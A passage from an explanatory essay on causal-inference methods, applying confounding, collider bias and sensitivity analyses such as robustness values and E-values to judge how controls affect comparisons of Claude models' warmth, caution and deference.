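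The data can sometimes show that a diagram is wrong. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that every diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent, and an analyst can test whether they are. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two models, and the diagram has no path from the model to user values. If users of one model voice emotional values twice as often as users of the other, the diagram is missing an arrow. A diagram that passes such a test may still be wrong, because different diagrams can imply the same independencies.

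### Three estimates side by side

Suppose model W scores 0.30 standard deviations higher than model R on warmth without controls, and 0.20 higher after controlling for a user value. W's users score 0.25 standard deviations higher than R's on that value, and the value's coefficient in the regression is 0.4. At least three causal explanations fit these numbers exactly.

| Story | True total effect | True direct effect |
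|---|---|---|
| People who already held the value chose W | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| W led users to voice the value, which made replies warmer | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| W led users to voice the value, which did nothing, but distress caused both voicing it and warmer replies | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The drop from 0.30 to 0.20 comes from removing confounding in the first story, from overcontrol in the second and from collider bias in the third. In the third story, the controlled estimate is neither the total effect nor the direct effect. A drop therefore doesn't show that the control worked. An unchanged estimate isn't reassuring either, because two errors can cancel.

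The estimate that uses only early controls helps here. In the first story, if users reveal the value in their opening message, controlling for it there gives 0.20. In the other two stories, users express the value only after reading W's replies, so this estimate stays at 0.30. Because it equals the total effect in all three stories, it is the best main estimate to report to someone who wants that effect. It can still be wrong if users arrive with a need that they reveal late.

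Researchers often stop after adding and dropping controls. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) counted 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that clearly set out a non-experimental causal strategy, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis. They also cite a review that found most non-experimental papers in economics relied on informal checks of whether the estimate changed. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that these informal checks have a basic problem, since the bias from recorded variables needn't reveal anything about the bias from unrecorded ones.

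### Does the model predict the control?

Overcontrol removes αγ and collider bias removes αλκ. Both terms contain α, the model's effect on what users say, so if α is close to zero, neither error can be large, whatever else is unobserved. This makes α the most useful quantity to estimate from logs.

To check whether a model changes how often its users voice a value, the analyst groups conversations with similar first messages, labels only what the users say later, and compares how often users of each model voice that value. A difference could mean that the model changed what people said, or that the users already differed in ways their first messages don't show. For example, two people who both write "Should I text my ex?" may be in very different emotional states.

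One check is to compare something neither model could have changed, such as the tasks these users brought in the month before either model came out. If the tasks differ, the grouping has failed to make the users alike. Cinelli and Hazlett caution that passing such a test is consistent with having no hidden confounders but doesn't prove there are none.

Grouping many thousands of messages also requires embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Embeddings lose some of the information in the text, and according to *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), the resulting bias is limited by how much the embedding misses about each of the two variables. If the full message would explain a further 4% of the remaining variation in each of the choice of model and the later user value, the two could have a correlation of up to 0.04 even if the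 model had no effect on users. Between two equally used models, that is a gap of 0.08 standard deviations in the user value, so a small α from this test needs confirmation from random assignment.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No test on the logs can rule out hidden confounding. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the data alone can't refute even the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. Sensitivity analysis instead shows how strong the omitted variables would have to be to overturn the result.

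Cinelli and Hazlett summarize the bias from an omitted variable as its "impact times its imbalance". In their example, a study of Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A sceptic might suspect that people in the centre of a village were injured more often and had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett say one could doubt such a large effect in small, fairly uniform villages.

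Many hidden causes have no natural unit, so Cinelli and Hazlett also propose the robustness value. This is the share of the remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f is the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which roughly equal the number of conversations.

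Sonnet 4.6 leads Opus 4.6 on Warmth vs. Rigor by 0.27 standard deviations. With equal numbers of conversations from each model, f is about 0.136 and the robustness value is 12.7%. A hidden trait could therefore account for the whole lead if it explained 12.7% of both the choice between the models and the variation in warmth. A trait that explained less of one would have to explain more of the other. To explain 12.7% of the choice, the trait would have to differ between the two models' users by about 0.7 standard deviations.

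VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, express the same idea in ratios. Suppose a hidden trait is p times as common among one model's users and makes the outcome q times as likely. It can then change the ratio between the models by at most

p × q / (p + q − 1)

The E-value is the size that p and q would both need to explain away an observed ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

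In the creative-writing data from Huang and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus showed strong support 1.46 times as often as the main Sonnet sample, so the E-value is 1.46 + √(1.46 × 0.46) = 2.28. If the difference came entirely from writers who want an enthusiastic collaborator, those writers would have to be 2.28 times as common among Opus's users and get strong support 2.28 times as often. VanderWeele and Ding say that twofold or threefold associations occur in medicine and social science but aren't especially common, and that it is rarer still for one variable to have associations that large with both the exposure and the outcome. Opus's lead is therefore fairly robust to hidden confounding, though a confounder this strong could exist.

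When a difference is measured in standard deviations, VanderWeele and Ding approximate the ratio as exp(0.91 × difference). The table gives both measures for three gaps from the 2026 study. The t-values assume that every conversation came from a different user.

| Gap | Size | t-value | Robustness value | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference, Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.6 | 0.05 | 11 | 2.5% | 1.27 |
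| Warmth, Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 62 | 12.7% | 1.88 |
| Caution, Opus 4.7 over Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 88 | 17.6% | 2.18 |

A fairly weak hidden trait could account for the first gap, even though the gap's t-value is far larger than chance would produce. VanderWeele and Ding show the same contrast in studies of breastfeeding. The link with childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while the link with ovarian cancer had a larger p-value of 0.006 and a larger E-value of 3.4. They set no threshold for the E-value, and they note that a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain a result but might not.

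Both measures assume that the controls already in the regression do not bias the estimate. An analyst who wants the total effect should therefore apply them to the estimate with early controls, because they would not detect the bias that late user values can add to the estimate with all controls. For direct effects, *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) develops a version based on the same shares of variation. When an employer picks one model for all its staff, a trait of the employer may be the hidden cause. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the robustness value to treatments that whole groups share.

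Cinelli and Hazlett show that the usual informal way of judging whether a hidden cause is plausible, by comparing it with a recorded one, can mislead, and they offer a formal comparison. An informal comparison might assume, for instance, that distress matters no more than task does. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the controls are correlated with the omitted variables, as user values and distress almost certainly are.

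### Bounds for selection bias

The E-value doesn't cover errors in the labels or the effect of filtering conversations. In 2019, Smith and VanderWeele derived separate bounds for the effect of filtering. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* explains that their method works for any yes-or-no outcome if the analyst can describe the hidden variables that link selection to the outcome.

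The earlier example of two equally warm models shows how the calculation works. After the analyst kept only users who voiced an emotional value, model A showed warmth in 53.3% of conversations and B in 26.7%, a ratio of 2.0. Distress made warmth 3 times as likely. It was also 5 times as common among A's remaining users (83.3%) as among B's (16.7%). The bound uses the same formula as before:

3 × 5 / (3 + 5 − 1) = 2.14

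Since 2.14 is larger than 2.0, selection could explain the whole gap. In a real study, the analyst would have to guess the 3 and the 5, then report how the answer changes with other guesses.

This bound applies to the conversations that passed the filter. The bound for all conversations multiplies two such factors, one for each model. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* notes that researchers who set inclusion criteria are often interested only in the selected group. This is true of Anthropic, which wants to describe subjective conversations.

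### One regression, several kinds of effect

A regression table usually lists a coefficient for every variable, which can lead readers to interpret them all the same way. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this mistake after the table where medical papers often report such results.

In their example, researchers want to estimate the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke, and control for smoking and age. Smoking and age affect both HIV and stroke, and age also affects smoking. If the diagram is right, the coefficient on HIV is a total effect. The coefficient on smoking is only a direct effect, because the regression holds HIV fixed, which removes any harm smoking does through HIV. The coefficient on age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

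If smoking and stroke also share an unrecorded cause, the coefficient on HIV is still correct, because controlling for smoking blocks the path through that cause. But the coefficients on smoking and age no longer measure any effect, even though they come from the same regression.

The same applies to a regression of warmth on the model, the language, the task and user values:

- The coefficient on the model leaves out whatever the model does by changing what users say.
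- The coefficient on the language leaves out differences in the tasks people bring as well as in the values they voice.
- The coefficient on user values includes the influence of distress and anything else that affects both users and replies. In the third story above it was 0.4, even though voicing the value had no effect on the replies.

*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* notes that a single model applies the same controls to every variable, although each variable may need different ones. Anthropic's study has this problem because it uses one set of controls for two comparisons that need different sets.

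Westreich and Greenland suggest a table that shows only the main effect, estimated under several sets of controls, with the controls listed in a footnote. Any other effect that matters should have its own regression or be labeled as a direct effect. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* is stricter and advises against interpreting the coefficients of confounders at all. The simplest table for comparing models has one row for each of the three estimates described earlier.

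### Judging the model comparison in the 2026 study

How well each of the three controls that Anthropic used serves its purpose depends on the comparison.

| Control | Comparing models | Comparing languages | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly a confounder | Mostly part of how communities differ | Labels from the first message only |
| Topic | A confounder at first, a mediator if the model changes the subject | Part of how communities differ, plus later changes of subject | First-message labels compared with whole-conversation labels |
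| User values | A confounder in the first message, a mediator and collider later | A mixture of culture, customs of expression and reactions to Claude | Labels for each turn, random assignment of models, replays of translated messages |

Task is the easiest control to defend. People bring more coding to Opus than to Sonnet, so leaving task out would make Opus look colder than it is. If the task labels are 80% accurate, part of that error remains, perhaps 0.04 standard deviations in Sonnet's favour.

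Controlling for topic probably distorts the estimate in the other direction if Sonnet more often turns practical conversations into personal ones. The size of this error is unknown.

Controlling for user values probably also makes Sonnet's lead in warmth look smaller than it is. The earlier rough estimates of overcontrol and collider bias add up to about 0.04 standard deviations, which would roughly cancel the error from imperfect task labels. These are guesses, but even if the true errors are three times as large, neither would erase a lead of 0.27.

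The direction of the distortion is harder to predict on Deference vs. Caution. Opus 4.7 often warns of risks without being asked. Some users may echo its concern, which would lead it to express more caution. Controlling for what those users say would then hide part of Opus's lean toward caution. Other users may object that they can decide for themselves. If that makes later replies more deferential, controlling for the objection makes Opus look more cautious than its users find it.

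A more pessimistic calculation shows how much could go wrong. Suppose swapping one model for another moves a user value by 0.3 standard deviations, and an unrecorded cause inflates the coefficient on that value by 0.3. The collider bias is then

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

This bias of 0.09 would affect the difference between two models, so it is best compared with the gaps between models. The leans Anthropic reports, which run from 0.08 to 0.24, are distances from the average of all three models. The bias could reverse the 0.05 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on Deference vs. Caution, but it is only a third of the 0.27 gap in warmth and about a quarter of the 0.38 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

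An effect of 0.3 standard deviations on user values is probably too high for two models from the same company. If half of users voice a value, a change of 5 percentage points in that share is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which lowers the bias to 0.03. The errors from several values can add up, however.

The large gaps are therefore probably real, at least in direction. The small ones, such as Sonnet's slightly greater deference than Opus 4.6's, could come from the controls.

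Anthropic could settle much of this by relabelling its data from first messages and running the α test. Outside researchers may also be able to help through a pilot that Anthropic began in February 2026, in which selected partners write questions that Claude answers about a sample of real conversations. Partners could usefully ask which values the user states before the assistant's first reply, and which values appear only later.

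### Judging the language comparison

Controlling for task and topic is appropriate for comparing how Claude answers similar requests in different languages, but not for comparing Hindi and Russian speakers' experiences with Claude.

User values are the weakest control here, because the labels also depend on how people express themselves. Suppose people state emotional values directly in one language and only hint at them in another. If the labeller records only stated values, the control would work better in the first language, and the resulting error could go in either direction. The translation test doesn't address this, because a translated conversation keeps the original speaker's way of expressing values.

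Averages for each language without controls would show what users get. Replaying first messages in the original language and in translation, with some originals in Hindi and others in Russian, would show how much the language itself changes the reply. If the gap in replays were close to the gap estimated with controls, it would support Anthropic's claim about "the same kind of request". If it were much smaller, unrecorded differences between requests would be a likely explanation for the discrepancy.

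### Whether reputations confirm the profiles

Anthropic's main argument for the method is that its profiles match how people see the models. It cites users who say that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff who describe Opus 4.6 as brief, and its own launch post, which called Sonnet 4.6 warm. The Decoder has objected that this isn't an independent check. People also form their impressions from ordinary conversations, with no controls. If those who want comfort choose Sonnet, they will have warm conversations and describe Sonnet as warm, even if Opus would have comforted them just as well. Sonnet's reputation for warmth then attracts more people who want comfort. Confounding alone could therefore produce both the reputation and the profile.

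The match is also weaker than it sounds. One reason is the doubt about Opus 4.7's rigor. Another is that staff associate Opus 4.6 with brevity, but Sonnet 4.6 leans further toward brevity. This second mismatch disappears if staff were comparing only the two Opus models, as they may have been.

Still, the argument has some value, because impressions of a model don't depend on Anthropic's labeller or regression, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* recommends combining imperfect sources of evidence whose limits are clear. If the controls had turned the warmest model into the coldest, someone would probably have noticed the mismatch. The match therefore makes a large reversal unlikely, but impressions are too vague to reveal an error of 0.05 or 0.09. Anthropic cites no similar impressions for the language results, so the argument doesn't support those.

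A blind test would be more convincing. People could read pairs of replies to the same first message, without knowing which model wrote which, and say which is warmer or more cautious. If their judgments ranked the models in the same order as the axes do, neither the models' reputations nor their usual users could explain the agreement.
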